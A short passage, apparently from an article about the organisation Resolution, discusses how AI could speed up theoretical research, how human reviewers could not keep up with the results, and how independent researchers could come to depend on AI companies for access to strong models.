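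Automation could still help a theorist with good judgement. Someone with ten candidate definitions could ask models to work out the consequences of each, and take days instead of years to drop those that led to absurd results. But there would then be too few people to judge the output. If models produced 200 interesting results a month and one expert could study 20 properly, the other 180 would go unread. AI may eventually judge the results too, though Resolution isn't confident that this will happen in time.

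Cheap exploration would also make outside researchers newly dependent on AI companies, because they need the strongest models to automate their work. Resolution expects companies will sometimes withhold those models for long periods or share them only with organisations that have strong security. Resolution hopes to spread the cost of security over many projects. A mathematician working alone on a $50,000 grant can't do that, and would have to use whatever models the companies had released to everyone.
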